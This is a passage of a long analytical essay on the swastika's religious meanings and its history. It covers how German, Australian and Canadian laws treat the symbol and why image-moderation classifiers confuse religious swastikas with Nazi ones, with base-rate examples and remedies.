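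Better classifiers wouldn't prevent most of these mistakes. The museum's and the song-maker's requests have identical wording, and so do the two requests for a plain flag. Any rule applied before publication must treat identical requests from the same country alike, so it will get one request in each pair wrong in both Germany and France, making at least four mistakes. The Auschwitz picture accounts for the other two. A provider could prevent those by refusing all invented camp scenes in both countries, but it would then also refuse a memorial's honest reconstruction of a barrack.

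The totals count each request equally, but real users make some requests more often than others. A provider in India surely gets far more requests for wedding invitations than for Nazi flags, so the strict rule would do much more harm there than the table suggests. In Germany, plain Nazi flags may make up a larger share of requests, which would strengthen the case for a separate German rule.

A company that also runs the platform where people publish can check a picture again when a user posts it, taking the caption and audience into account. X could do this for pictures from Grok. Under its 2025 guidance, OpenAI already applied an extra rule to the public feed of Sora, its video app, and removed content glorifying hatred from it. When a user posts a picture, a company could allow the private flag but block the public one, and it could read the caption on the Auschwitz picture. It can't do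 this if the user downloads the picture and posts it somewhere else.

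## The swastika in Hindu, Buddhist and Jain practice and in law

The strict rule in the comparison above blocked a wedding invitation that was lawful in all four countries. The swastika on such an invitation is a wish for the couple's good fortune. Its name comes from the Sanskrit word *svastika* ("well-being, fortune or good luck"), built from *su* ("good") and *asti* ("it is"). The sign is a cross with four equal arms, each bent at a right angle. The top arm bends right in the right-facing form and left in the left-facing form.

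The oldest known swastika is believed to be an etching on mammoth ivory, about 12,000 years old, from what is now Ukraine. The Buddhist Council of Western Australia gave this account to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee (2023), which was examining a proposed Australian ban on Nazi symbols.

### Doorways, temples and account books

Hindus draw the swastika on temples, altars, doorways and account books, often to mark an entrance or a beginning. At Diwali, the autumn festival of lights, many merchants in western India start new account books and draw a swastika on the first page. Families also decorate the floor outside their door with lamps and patterns, often including a swastika, made from coloured powder, rice flour or petals.

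A Hindu wedding invitation usually opens by invoking the gods, above all Ganesha, whom Hindus ask to remove obstacles before they begin anything new. The card may show a swastika with a lamp, a peacock feather or the sacred syllable Om. The swastika's four arms have no single agreed meaning. Hindus connect them with the four Vedas (the oldest Hindu scriptures), the stages of life, the goals of life, the seasons or the points of the compass.

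In Buddhism, the swastika's arms may represent the Four Noble Truths, the Buddha's teaching about suffering and how to end it. Sculptors often place the sign on the Buddha's chest. Chinese had a sign with the same shape and a similar meaning to the Sanskrit one before Buddhism arrived. Japanese maps mark Buddhist temples with a small left-facing swastika, so maps of central Kyoto show many of them.

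For Jains, the swastika is the primary holy symbol. Its four arms stand for the four states into which a being can be born: heavenly being, human, being in hell, or animal or plant. A being's karma determines which comes next. Three dots above the swastika stand for correct faith, understanding and conduct, which together lead out of the cycle of rebirth. A crescent with a single dot at the top represents the perfect state of those who have left the cycle.

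The modern Jain emblem combines these symbols with a raised hand. If an image generator leaves out the swastika, the emblem loses its symbol for the cycle of rebirth and keeps only the symbols for the way out of it. The Jain federation in North America itself uses a version with an Om in place of the swastika, because so many people there would misread the original.

### From Troy to the Nazi flag

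The swastika's adoption by German nationalists had its origins in the study of languages. In the late 18th century, European scholars recognised that Sanskrit was related to Greek, Latin and the Germanic languages. Others later imagined an ancient people, the "Aryans", who had spread the original language across two continents, and looked for traces of them in Europe's prehistory.

In the 1870s the German archaeologist Heinrich Schliemann found swastikas on objects from the ruins of Troy. He consulted two leading Sanskrit scholars, Émile-Louis Burnouf and Max Müller, and compared the signs with similar ones on ancient pots from Germany. He concluded that the swastika had been an important religious symbol of Europe's remote Indo-European ancestors.

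This was weak reasoning, because different peoples could easily have invented a cross with bent ends independently, and the Chinese, who did not speak an Indo-European language, also had one. But the argument gave nationalists an apparently ancient badge for a supposed race. By the early 20th century, antisemitic groups in Germany and Austria were using the swastika as an "Aryan" sign. Elsewhere in the West it was still an ordinary lucky charm. Matilde Moisant, an American pilot, wore a swastika medallion on her uniform in 1912.

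The Nazi party adopted its swastika flag in 1920, and in 1935 the regime made it Germany's only national flag. Hitler called the emblem a holy sign of the Germanic peoples and said it stood for the victory of "Aryan man", according to *Rheims Symbole Rechte Szene*, a German guide to far-right symbols. The Allies banned the emblem in 1945.

Nikunj Trivedi, a Hindu commentator whom the Senate committee cites, argues instead that Hitler took his emblem from hooked crosses in medieval Christian art and that the religious swastika had nothing to do with it. There is some basis for this, since Hitler briefly attended a school at Lambach Abbey in Austria, where an abbot's coat of arms contains a hooked cross. But Hitler explained the sign in terms of race, not Christianity, and nationalists had been using it that way before he entered politics. The evidence better fits a 2008 resolution by Hindu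 and Jewish leaders, which describes the Nazi emblem as a distorted version of the Hindu sign, which the Third Reich misappropriated.

### Arms, tilt, dots and colour

The Senate committee noted that the two signs may be "visually indistinguishable". Popular advice for telling them apart still relies on the direction of the arms, the tilt, the dots and the colour.

The direction of a swastika does not reliably show whether it is religious or Nazi. The best-known rule, that the Nazi swastika faces right and the religious one faces left, works for the temple symbol on Japanese maps, but Hindus and Jains mostly use the right-facing form, as the Nazis did. The swastika on a thin Nazi flag also faces left when seen from behind or in a flipped photograph. German authorities don't rely on direction either. *Verbotene Kennzeichen rechtsextremistischer Organisationen*, a list of banned signs from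 the state of Brandenburg, includes the mirror image of the Nazi swastika.

Tilt is a slightly better clue, because the swastika on the Nazi flag stands on one corner and most religious swastikas stand flat. But Hitler's personal standard had an upright swastika, and a floor pattern looks tilted when photographed from the side. In Australia, changing the angle a little doesn't make a Nazi emblem legal. The Attorney-General's Department's *Prohibited symbols offences* gives a Nazi swastika with slightly skewed lines as an example of a prohibited lookalike.

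Four dots between the arms suggest Hindu use, and three dots and a crescent above the swastika are strong evidence of Jain use. The absence of these marks shows very little, since the swastika on a Buddha's chest usually has no dots. If moderators relied on the dots, neo-Nazis could add them to their flags.

Colour is also an unreliable way to tell a religious swastika from a Nazi one. The Nazi flag is black, white and red, while Hindus often draw the sign in red or yellow. But the sign is black on Japanese maps, a stone carving is the colour of the stone, and many Nazi badges were silver or gold. Old photographs may show no colour. Straight lines aren't a reliable test either, because the Brandenburg list also includes a curved form that resembles the emblems of two Nazi women's organisations.

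Several of these features together are much better evidence than any one alone. A black, tilted, right-facing swastika in a white circle on a red flag is almost certainly the Nazi emblem. A small, upright, gold swastika on a plain background could be a pendant from a Jain jeweller or a piece of Nazi memorabilia.

In such cases the setting and the other objects have to decide. Ganesha, oil lamps and grains of rice suggest worship, while an eagle, an armband or SS runes suggest Nazism. Suppose a user asks a generator for a Diwali floor pattern and gets a black, tilted swastika in a white circle on red tiles, surrounded by lamps. Most of the visual rules indicate the Nazi emblem, but the lamps and the request make the religious meaning much more likely. (The user might still want it redrawn.)

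A symbol's surroundings can also mislead a moderator. If a vandal sprays a swastika on a Hindu temple, the sign may well be an attack on the people who worship there, even though the picture shows a temple. The Raelian movement, a small modern religion, has a swastika inside a six-pointed star as its official symbol. A moderator unfamiliar with the movement could easily take this for a comparison of Israel with Nazi Germany, like the one on the Berlin placard. In a close case, a moderator may need to check the caption, the account's other posts or the place where the sign appeared.

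### Swastika or Hakenkreuz

Many Hindu, Buddhist and Jain groups want English speakers to call the Nazi emblem the *Hakenkreuz* ("hooked cross"), as Germans do, and to keep "swastika" for the religious sign. Their main complaint is that the sacred word has come to mean hatred. Each report that "vandals sprayed swastikas" reinforces that meaning, and a family with the sign on its door has to explain it to the neighbours. A law that bans "the swastika" would give the confusion official support.

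Some Jewish leaders and organisations have supported the distinction. Participants in the Second Hindu-Jewish Leadership Summit, which produced the 2008 resolution, recognised that the sign had been sacred to Hindus for millennia before the Nazis used it. In Canada, Hindu campaigners for the change say they worked with Jewish partners. Those partners give up little by supporting it, because the Nazi emblem is just as objectionable under its German name. The Executive Council of Australian Jewry defends a ban by arguing that public displays of Nazi symbols are acts of menace and intimidation. That argument doesn't depend on the word "swastika" or apply to a Diwali pattern.

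There are reasonable objections to the new name. Most English speakers know what a swastika is, and many have never heard of a Hakenkreuz. English-language history books and survivors' testimony use the familiar word, so a pupil who learns only the new one will have more trouble finding and understanding them. Renaming the emblem also does not change its shape, which can frighten a Holocaust survivor whatever it is called.

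A historian could also object that using two names suggests the signs are unrelated. The Nazis inherited the emblem from nationalists who valued it partly for its supposed link with ancient Aryans, and separate names could hide that history.

The last objection works well against Trivedi's version of the history but less well against the renaming itself, because people can use different names for two uses of a shape and still teach that one grew out of the other. Writers can mostly avoid the recognition problem by saying "Nazi Hakenkreuz", since the first word explains the second. "Nazi swastika" is even clearer to most readers, but it keeps the link between the Sanskrit word and the emblem that the religious groups want to end.

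German usage isn't fully consistent either. The Brandenburg list calls the curved Nazi variant a "Swastika-Kreuz", so a filter that took "swastika" to mean the religious sign and "Hakenkreuz" to mean the Nazi one would misclassify that entry.

### The 2007 proposal for a European ban

The European Union had already failed once to agree on a ban before Hindus objected to one. Calls for a ban grew in early 2005 after Britain's Prince Harry wore a swastika armband to a costume party, as Riegert (2005), in *EU Scraps Plans to Outlaw Nazi Symbols*, reports. Luxembourg's justice minister proposed a ban on displaying symbols that incite hatred and violence. Britain, Denmark, Hungary and Italy replied that it could restrict freedom of expression, according to World Jewish Congress' *Ministers shelve plans for EU-wide ban of Nazi symbols*, and the ministers dropped the idea that February. (Hungary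 had a symbol ban of its own at the time.)

Germany took over the EU presidency in January 2007 and said it wanted common rules against Holocaust denial and the display of Nazi symbols. Ramesh Kallidai of the Hindu Forum of Britain objected that a ban on the swastika would discriminate against Hindus, according to the Pluralism Project's *Hindus Opposing EU Swastika Ban* (2007). He compared it to banning the Christian cross because the Ku Klux Klan had burned crosses to terrorise Black people. Hindus in Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Italy planned to lobby every member state, the European Commission and the European Parliament, according to Ynetnews' *Hindus oppose call for swastika ban*.

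Kallidai's comparison is a strong argument against banning the swastika's shape, but a weaker one against banning Nazi symbols, which was what Germany had proposed. Virginia's cross-burning statute likewise targeted intimidation and did not ban the cross. Still, Hindus had reason to worry about how 27 countries would word their bans and whether police would distinguish religious swastikas from Nazi ones.

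On 29 January, Germany announced that its plan would not include a ban on symbols "such as swastikas". DW's *No Ban for Swastikas* (2007) presents this as following the Hindu protests, but they may not have been the cause. Hinduism Today (2007) had reason to credit the protesters, yet it remarked that none of the articles it found on the announcement mentioned the protests. Another possible explanation is the free-speech objections that had defeated the 2005 proposal, especially as Germany also left the punishment of Holocaust deniers to the member states. The framework decision the EU adopted in 2008 covers denial and incitement and contains no general ban on symbols.

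### Religious use under German law

The main laws compared here all leave room for the religious swastika, but they do it differently.

| Law | How it identifies the Nazi sign | What protects the religious sign |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 86a | As the symbol of a listed organisation | The link to that organisation, and the courts' narrow reading of the offence |
| New South Wales (2022) | "Nazi symbol" | An exception for Buddhism, Hinduism and Jainism |
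| Victoria (2022) | "Nazi symbol", with an introductory statement on the religious sign | An exception for genuine religious or cultural purposes |
| Australia, federal (2023) | "Nazi hakenkreuz" | An exception for religious purposes that are not against the public interest |
| Canada (2026) | "Nazi Hakenkreuz" | The requirement that the display wilfully promotes hatred |

Germany's ban has no express religious exception, but it covers only the symbols of listed organisations, and a swastika on a temple door doesn't stand for the Nazi party. Trips-Hebert's survey of German rulings doesn't mention the religious swastika, which suggests that prosecutions over it are at least uncommon. The closest comparison in the survey is the Odal rune, which courts judge by its context.

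The comparison with the rune is imperfect because Nazi organisations were only some of its many users, while in Germany the swastika is above all the Nazi party's emblem. The ban also covers confusingly similar signs, so a judge who looked only at the shape could treat many temple carvings as illegal.

Judges are supposed to consider more than a symbol's shape. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that the narrow reading of the ban, which protects a crossed-out swastika, also protects any other use that plainly doesn't conflict with the ban's purpose. A Buddha with a swastika on his chest neither revives a banned organisation nor suggests that Germany tolerates one. The social-adequacy clause could also cover religious use because its list of exempt purposes ends with "similar purposes", although it doesn't name religion.

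Germany's approach works well in obvious cases but is less helpful to a Hindu shopkeeper in Cologne who displays a plain, right-facing swastika in her window with no lamp or deity beside it. She would probably win in court, but the code doesn't mention her religion, so she has no provision to show a police officer, and a small picture of Ganesha next to the swastika might protect her better than any legal argument.

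### Exceptions in Australian law

Australian legislators wrote exemptions for religious use of the swastika into their laws. Under the New South Wales Act of 2022, displaying a swastika in connection with Buddhism, Hinduism or Jainism is not an offence. This exemption leaves out others who use the sign, such as followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement from China. They would have to rely on the Act's general exception for a reasonable excuse.

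The New South Wales Act also sets a fine of up to 55,000 Australian dollars for a corporation that knowingly displays a Nazi symbol in public. A provider with a public gallery might need to distinguish the Nazi swastika from the religious one to avoid this fine.

Victoria's law opens with a statement that distinguishes the "ancient and auspicious symbol" from the Nazi version, as Mondaq's *Nazi symbol prohibition in Victoria* reports. Parliament of Victoria's *Summary Offences Amendment (Nazi Symbol Prohibition) Bill 2022* (2022) illustrates the religious exception with three examples:

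- a Hindu shopkeeper who displays a swastika in the front window for good luck
- a Jain who draws one on a new vehicle before using it
- a Buddhist temple with a statue of Buddha that has one on the chest

The first example would be enough to resolve the Cologne shopkeeper's case. However, the Victorian bill, as introduced, required the person displaying the sign to show that they had acted reasonably and in good faith. A believer could therefore have to justify an ordinary custom in court.

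The exception may also come too late to prevent a mistaken police order. *About the Nazi symbol ban* (2023), a factsheet on the law, states that police in Victoria can order someone to remove a Nazi swastika from public view and that refusing is an offence. It also states that the law isn't meant to ban genuine religious or cultural use, but an officer who mistakes a religious swastika for the Nazi one could still order a Hindu family to remove it. Victoria has since extended the ban to other Nazi symbols and to gestures without changing the religious and cultural exceptions, according to the Victorian Government's *About the Nazi symbol and gesture ban*.

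Australian federal law forbids the public display of the "Nazi hakenkreuz", the SS double rune and anything likely to be mistaken for them. Naming only two signs avoids some conflicts with other religions. The Australian Christian Lobby had warned the Senate committee that a broad ban on Nazi symbols could affect Celtic crosses.

Because of the lookalike rule, a religious swastika can still fall within the definition, so the exception matters. Under the text that parliament passed in 2023, reproduced in AustLII's *Prohibited symbols and Nazi salute*, a display is not an offence if a reasonable person would consider that it has a religious purpose and isn't contrary to the public interest. Parliament made the absence of such a purpose part of the offence, but listed other exceptions, such as opposing Nazism, as defences for which the accused must produce some evidence. The prosecution therefore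 seems to have to show that a display was not religious, which is easier on believers than the Victorian bill was.

The federal law treats material on a public website as displayed in a public place, so it can apply to AI-generated images posted there as well as to physical symbols on a doorstep. If a user in Sydney posts an AI-generated Diwali card with a swastika, the religious exception should cover it. The separate ban on trading in Nazi symbols exempts goods intended for a religious purpose, which gives similar protection to a printer who sells AI-generated wedding invitations with swastikas.

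The same exception protects other religious signs that extremists have taken over. The Australian Government's *Prohibited hate symbols* gives the example of the Shahada, the Muslim declaration of faith, which appears on the flag of Islamic State. Filtering out every use of the Shahada because of the flag is the same mistake as filtering out every swastika.

### Canada's Combatting Hate Act

Canada's Bill C-9 received royal assent on 18 June 2026, and its provisions are due to come into force on 18 July, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada’s stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026).

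The bill originally used the word "swastika" for the Nazi emblem. On 9 December 2025, a committee of the House of Commons replaced it with "Nazi Hakenkreuz" on a proposal from the MP Anthony Housefather. South Asian Herald's *C-9 Takes Effect Across Canada* (2026), an article from the campaigners' side, credits the change to the Coalition of Hindus of North America and its partners, including Buddhist, Jain, Jewish and Indigenous groups, which sent politicians nearly 9,000 emails. According to New India Abroad (2026), the coalition argued that the law should distinguish a sacred sign from the Nazi emblem.

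The new name probably matters less in court than the rest of the offence. Under the Parliament of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* (2026), displaying the emblem in public is a crime only if the person wilfully promotes hatred against an identifiable group by doing so. The maximum sentence is two years, and a prosecution needs the Attorney General's consent. A Hindu family with a swastika on its door isn't promoting hatred, whatever the emblem is called. A neighbour's distress wouldn't change that, since under the Act a statement doesn't promote hatred solely because it hurts or offends.

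The Act has no express exception for the religious swastika. Its defence for legitimate purposes lists journalism, education and art but not religion, though the list is introduced by "including", so religious purposes could also qualify. The Act also repeals an older defence for good-faith opinions on religious subjects, but that defence applied to other offences, concerning the promotion of hatred and antisemitism, so its repeal doesn't make a religious swastika illegal.

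Canada's requirement of hatred also makes its ban much narrower than Germany's. A person who posts a generated Nazi flag in Toronto as a thoughtless joke may well commit no offence, while the same post in Berlin is punishable. Because Canadian law doesn't punish display alone, it can protect the religious sign without a detailed exception. The new wording may matter more outside court, for example if schools, police and companies that write content rules copy it.

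## Why classifiers block the religious swastika

Australia's exceptions and Canada's new name for the Nazi emblem protect a Hindu family from prosecution, but a classifier may still block the family's images if it treats every swastika as the Nazi one. The mistake can come from the list of categories, the training pictures, the labels people give them, the vision encoder or the threshold. Companies publish a fair amount about their categories and much less about the other steps, so the explanation of those steps relies more on inference.

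### Categories with no place for the religious sign

In October 2020 Amazon added a "Hate Symbols" label to its image-recognition service. AWS offered the label to social media companies, broadcasters, advertisers and online shops in *Amazon Rekognition adds support for six new content moderation categories* (2020). It divided the label into "Nazi Party", "White Supremacy" and "Extremist", with no class for religious use, so a picture of a swastika on a temple door could get either a hate label or no label. Amazon may well have trained the service to leave such pictures unlabelled, so the list of classes doesn't prove that the service mistakes religious swastikas for hate symbols. But the service can't report that it found a swastika and classified it as harmless, which makes such mistakes harder to notice.

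Two companies that sell moderation software distinguish the Nazi swastika from the religious one. Hive's *Visual Moderation* defines its Nazi class as covering swastikas in the party's style, "i.e., clockwise form", and exempts the left-facing sign of older Eurasian cultures. But Hindus and Jains also mostly use the clockwise, or right-facing, form. A classifier that followed this definition exactly would allow the temple symbols on Japanese maps but flag most Hindu wedding invitations. Hive's classifier may do better than its definition because it was trained on labelled pictures, which could include Hindu examples.

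Sightengine's *Hate & Offensive Content Detection* describes a better arrangement, in which the classifier gives one score for Nazi symbols and another, "asian_swastika", for the swastika in settings such as Hinduism and Buddhism. An online shop can block pictures with a high Nazi score and ignore the other score. However, both scores belong to a group called "offensive", so a developer who blocks anything with a high score in that group will block a Hindu wedding invitation even though the classifier recognised its swastika as religious.

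OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that can't make this mistake, though only because its "hate" category covers text alone. A picture sent without text always scores 0 for hate, whether it shows a Diwali floor pattern or a Nazi flag. (The monitor that screens ChatGPT's pictures is a separate system.)

### Where the training pictures come from

A common explanation for the mistake is that classifiers learn mostly from Western pictures. This is hard to test for CLIP, a widely used OpenAI encoder that *Hate in Plain Sight* found in the safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in Q16 (a classifier for unsafe images) and in the LLaVA family of models. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of pictures and text from the web, but *Understanding and Detecting Hateful Content using Contrastive Learning* (González-Pizarro and Zannettou, 2022) points out that the company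 hasn't published exactly how it collected them. Outsiders therefore can't count how many came from India.

Geographic audits of ImageNet and Open Images, two older collections of labelled photographs, found that most of the pictures whose origin could be identified came from North America and Europe. This makes the explanation plausible, but CLIP was trained on a different and much larger collection. Díaz and colleagues suggest that auditors use metadata such as the sources' web addresses. That works only for collections with published sources, and an address ending in ".com" is weak evidence of where a photographer lives.

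Even a complete count by country wouldn't settle the question for swastikas, because an encoder like CLIP learns from captions. An Indian family might caption a photograph of its doorstep "Happy Diwali" without mentioning the sign, while an American newspaper might write "vandals sprayed swastikas on a school". CLIP could then link the word "swastika" mainly with hatred even if half of its training pictures came from India. A more useful audit would find every picture that contains the sign, have people sort them by how the sign is used, and compare the captions.

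CLIP does learn links of this kind. González-Pizarro and Zannettou used it to search 5.8 million images from the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan for matches to antisemitic and Islamophobic phrases. A phrase about gassing Jews that didn't mention Hitler still matched pictures of him. A similar link between the hooked cross and Nazism could make a temple carving match a Nazi phrase, but they didn't set out to test religious symbols.

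The claim that annotators know only the swastika's Nazi meaning is a reasonable guess. In the 4chan study, the two researchers did all the labelling themselves, and much less is public about who labels pictures for commercial classifiers. Checks on whether annotators agree wouldn't reveal the problem, because annotators who all mistook a Jain emblem for a Nazi one would agree with each other.

### From features to a score

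As a formula, the weighted score of a simple classifier is

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1z_1+\dots+w_nz_n)}}$$

Here $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the encoder's numbers, and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$.

Suppose $z_1$ is 1 when the picture contains a hooked cross and $z_2$ is 1 when it contains oil lamps. (Real encoders don't separate things so neatly.) If the training set has thousands of Nazi flags and hardly any Diwali patterns, training will leave the weight on lamps near zero. With $b=-4$, $w_1=6$ and $w_2=0$, a Nazi flag and a lamplit floor pattern containing a hooked cross both score 0.88. Adding enough correctly labelled Diwali patterns might change $w_2$ to −5. The floor pattern would then score 0.05, while the flag would stay at 0.88.

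It isn't clear that encoders group pictures by shape, as this explanation of the mistake usually assumes. *Hate in Plain Sight* hid slurs in ordinary scenes and found that CLIP grouped the pictures by the visible scene rather than the hidden word. An encoder might likewise place a photograph of a decorated doorstep far from a photograph of a rally, even if both contain a swastika. The analogy is weak, though, because the slurs were hidden and the swastika would be plainly visible. The risk of wrongly blocking a religious swastika is probably greatest for pictures with hardly any scene, such as a pendant on a white background or a small greeting-card graphic.

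The confidence threshold is the last place where the mistake can enter. Cloudinary, which stores and processes images for other websites, can screen them with Amazon's categories. By default, it rejects an image at a confidence of 0.5, whether the category is gambling, nudity or hate symbols. A website that keeps this default presumably applies it in every country, so a customer in Gujarat gets the same threshold as one in Saxony.

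### Base rates and context

The same detector's flags can be almost all right on one website and almost all wrong on another. The table shows results for a hypothetical detector that flags 95% of all swastikas, religious or Nazi, and nothing else. It is tested on 1,000 swastika pictures from each of two invented websites, and a flag counts as right if the picture shows the Nazi emblem.

| | Forum for Nazi memorabilia | Shop for wedding invitations |
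|---|---|---|
| Nazi swastikas | 990 | 10 |
| Religious swastikas | 10 | 990 |
| Pictures flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Flags that are right | 99% | 1% |

The detector can't distinguish the two signs at all. A company that tested it only on the forum could still honestly advertise it as 99% reliable, because that figure only reflects what people post there.

Evidence from the rest of the picture can distinguish them. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a swastika is Nazi ($N$) rather than religious ($R$) after someone has seen the evidence $E$:

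$$\frac{P(N\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(N)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid N)}{P(E\mid R)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing the evidence, which are 99 to 1 on the forum and 1 to 99 in the shop. The second is how often the evidence appears with one sign divided by how often it appears with the other. For the detector's flag, this is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so a flag doesn't change the odds.

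Suppose oil lamps appear in 30% of pictures of religious swastikas and 0.3% of pictures of Nazi ones. Seeing lamps then divides the odds that a swastika is Nazi by 100. On the forum, the odds fall from 99:1 to about 1:1, so a moderator there should still look closer. In the shop, they fall to 1:9,900.

Context can also make the Nazi emblem more likely. If an eagle holding the swastika appears in 20% of the Nazi pictures but only 0.02% of the religious ones, seeing it multiplies the odds of the Nazi emblem by 1,000. Even in the wedding shop, a picture with the eagle is about 91% likely to show the Nazi emblem.

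Several clues together are stronger evidence than one, but a classifier can't multiply their effects as if they were independent. Lamps, marigolds and a picture of Ganesha tend to appear in the same photographs, so once two of them are present, the third adds much less than it would alone.

### Measured errors

The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) helps explain why wrongful removals are hard to count. The Board, which reviews decisions by Facebook's owner Meta, considered three Instagram posts with symbols that hate groups and other people both use. One showed a woman whose face covering bore the words "Slavic Army" and a kolovrat, a type of swastika that neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use. Meta treats the kolovrat as a violation unless it appears in a context the company allows, such as political discussion.

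A majority of the Board agreed that the post glorified white nationalism. A minority objected to automatically linking Slavic pride with white nationalism, and saw the removal as a sign of excessive enforcement.

Meta's records don't show how many harmless kolovrats the company removes. The Board found that Meta doesn't collect detailed enough data on how it enforces these rules, and Meta admitted that it had never completed a systematic audit of two of its three symbol lists. The decision concerned the kolovrat and the Odal rune, but Meta would need the same kind of data to count its mistakes about the Hindu, Buddhist or Jain swastika.

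Published error rates for similar tasks are high. In the 4chan study, CLIP had a precision of 0.54, so nearly half of the test pictures it flagged were neither antisemitic nor Islamophobic. Hive and Sightengine describe their Nazi and religious classes without giving error rates.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, August 2026) describes a related mistake. The researchers asked four older models to judge 500 memes, half of them hateful, and to explain each answer. Two of the models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, flagged a neutral meme that contained the word "Jewish". LLaVA-7B called the text a derogatory statement about someone's religion, and Claude 3 Haiku cited offensive stereotypes, although the meme contained neither.

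Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the word "Jewish" alone triggered the flag. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' explanations, which may not reflect the real cause. They could have tested it by replacing the word and running the meme again. Judging by the published precision and recall, the four models wrongly flagged between about 13% and 34% of the harmless memes. Many of those memes are deliberately misleading, so the rate for ordinary pictures should be lower. These results don't measure how the models treat swastikas, though a symbol, like a word, could plausibly outweigh its context.

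A direct test of the religious swastika would need four sets of pictures:

- religious swastikas from Hindu, Buddhist and Jain settings, in both directions and several colours
- the same pictures with the sign edited out, to check that the sign causes the block and not something else in the scene
- Nazi swastikas in a similar range of sizes and styles
- plain swastikas with no setting, which the researchers would report separately because even experts can't assign them to one use

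People from each tradition and historians of Nazism would label the pictures before any classifier was tested on them. The researchers would then publish the share of each tradition's religious swastikas that a classifier blocked and the share of Nazi swastikas it missed at the same threshold. The samples would have to be fairly large, because even a classifier that blocked none of 300 wedding invitations could have a true error rate of about 1%.

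Testing an image generator would also require prompts. Researchers could request "a Diwali floor pattern with a swastika" and the same pattern without one, repeat each request many times because the results vary, and compare the refusal rates. They should also inspect the images, since a generator may omit the swastika without notice.

### What the remedies cost

Training on paired examples addresses the cause most directly. If the training set shows the same swastika on a doorstep, a statue of Buddha, an armband and a rally banner, the shape no longer predicts the label, so the classifier has to use the surroundings.

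This may require retraining the encoder as well. *Hate in Plain Sight* describes an experiment with about 3,000 optical illusions, half of which hid hateful messages and half harmless ones such as digits or the shape of a chair. A simple classifier on top of an unchanged CLIP classified 62% of the test images correctly. Retraining CLIP too raised this to 82%, and another training method reached 94%. Swastikas in plain view should be easier to learn than hidden messages, but a company that keeps its encoder unchanged could still get poor results. It would also have to pay people who know the traditions to label the pairs.

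Another approach is to find the shape first and judge the context afterwards. A detector that needs little computing power flags any picture with a hooked cross, and a larger model or a person then considers the objects, the caption and the request. If one picture in 1,000 contains a hooked cross, only that one needs the second check. Meta does something similar with the Odal rune, which it judges in context only when a post reaches its specialist teams. This leaves harmless runes up, but also any hateful post that nobody refers to the specialists. A larger model may also react to the swastika as the two models in the meme study seem to have reacted to "Jewish".

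Setting a different threshold for each region takes less work, and AWS already suggests that customers use its labels to write different rules for different places. The adjustment can be large. A well-calibrated classifier trained on the memorabilia forum would give a plain swastika a score of 0.99, because 99% of the swastikas there are Nazi emblems. In the wedding shop, the correct score is 0.01. To block only pictures that are more likely Nazi than religious, the shop would need a threshold of about 0.9999 instead of 0.5.

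Countries differ from each other much less than these two websites do. If thresholds were set by country, Hindu families in Leicester would get the British one, and a neo-Nazi in Mumbai would get the Indian one. OpenAI also warns developers that rules based on its scores, such as thresholds, may need adjusting whenever it upgrades the underlying model.

People who know the traditions can resolve cases that a classifier gets wrong, but at 30 seconds a picture, one person would need about eight hours to review the 950 flags from the wedding shop. Users won't wait that long for a generated picture, so these reviewers would be more useful to a provider handling appeals, checking samples of blocked pictures and writing the guidance for annotators.

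To help decide where to send reviewers, the Oversight Board asked Meta to build an alarm that goes off when a sudden spike in removals involving a symbol suggests that the company is removing many harmless posts. Such an alarm should detect a classifier that starts blocking floor patterns in the week of Diwali, but it would probably miss one that wrongly blocks a few Jain emblems every day, because the number of removals never jumps.

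### Extremists who claim to be religious

The main objection to any religious exception is that neo-Nazis will use it as cover. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, one contributor argues that extremists put the kolovrat and the Odal rune in harmless-looking posts to get past moderators while their audience recognises the meaning. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, acknowledges the swastika's older use but says the Nazis "permanently converted" it into a symbol of hate, according to The Forward. A critic of an Instagram filter with a swastika tattoo told the newspaper that the typical person with that tattoo doesn't mean it as a Hindu symbol.

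The critic's argument depends on base rates, so it may well be right about American teenagers trying on a tattoo but would be wrong about people ordering wedding invitations in Gujarat. For the shop in the table, blocking every swastika to catch ten Nazi ones would also reject 990 religious ones.

An exception also doesn't have to depend on what users say about themselves. The Oversight Board looked at a second Instagram post in which a woman wore an iron cross with a swastika and a T-shirt with a rifle and the words "Defend Europe". The caption contained an Odal rune and symbols that formed another rifle. Calling the rune ancient heritage wouldn't have helped her, because the rest of the post indicated white supremacy. A moderator can likewise ignore the word "Hindu" in the caption of a picture of a swastika armband.

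Some extremist posts will still get through. The third post the Board reviewed offered prints of an Odal rune wrapped around a sword, with a history of the rune that left out its use by the Nazis. Meta and the Board allowed it because nothing in the post clearly referred to a hateful ideology. The seller may have been sincere or may have known that extremists would buy the prints, and the post alone couldn't show which.

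If an image generator accepts religious requests, a user can ask for a "Hindu swastika", crop out the surrounding lamps and paste the sign onto a red flag. A provider can limit this by having the generator draw the sign in a religious setting and refuse to move it to a flag or an armband. Refusing the original request would do little to prevent misuse, because anyone can draw a hooked cross with a pen in a few seconds. It would mainly affect users such as a Hindu who wants a detailed wedding invitation, which is much harder to draw by hand.

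## Why classifiers miss coded extremist images

A filter that blocks every swastika still lets through a picture of a T-shirt with the number 88, which neo-Nazis use for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. *Coded extremist imagery* carries an extremist message to insiders through altered, obscure, numeric or hidden signs, and sometimes through style alone. A detector can miss such a picture because it hasn't learned what the sign means, or because it fails to find a sign it has learned.

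### Kinds of coded image

Most of the examples below come from brochures that two German states publish to help people recognise far-right signs: *Rechtsextremismus* (2023), from the Ministerium des Innern und für Sport Rheinland-Pfalz, and *Kennzeichen und Symbole der Rechtsextremisten* (2024), from the Landesamt für Verfassungsschutz Hessen.

| Kind | Example | What a detector needs to know | Does German law reach it? |
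|---|---|---|---|
| Number codes | 88, 18 | Whether the number is a code or just a shirt number, an age or a year | Usually not |
| Runes and the black sun | Odal rune | What the other signs and words in the picture suggest | Only if it appears as a banned organisation's emblem |
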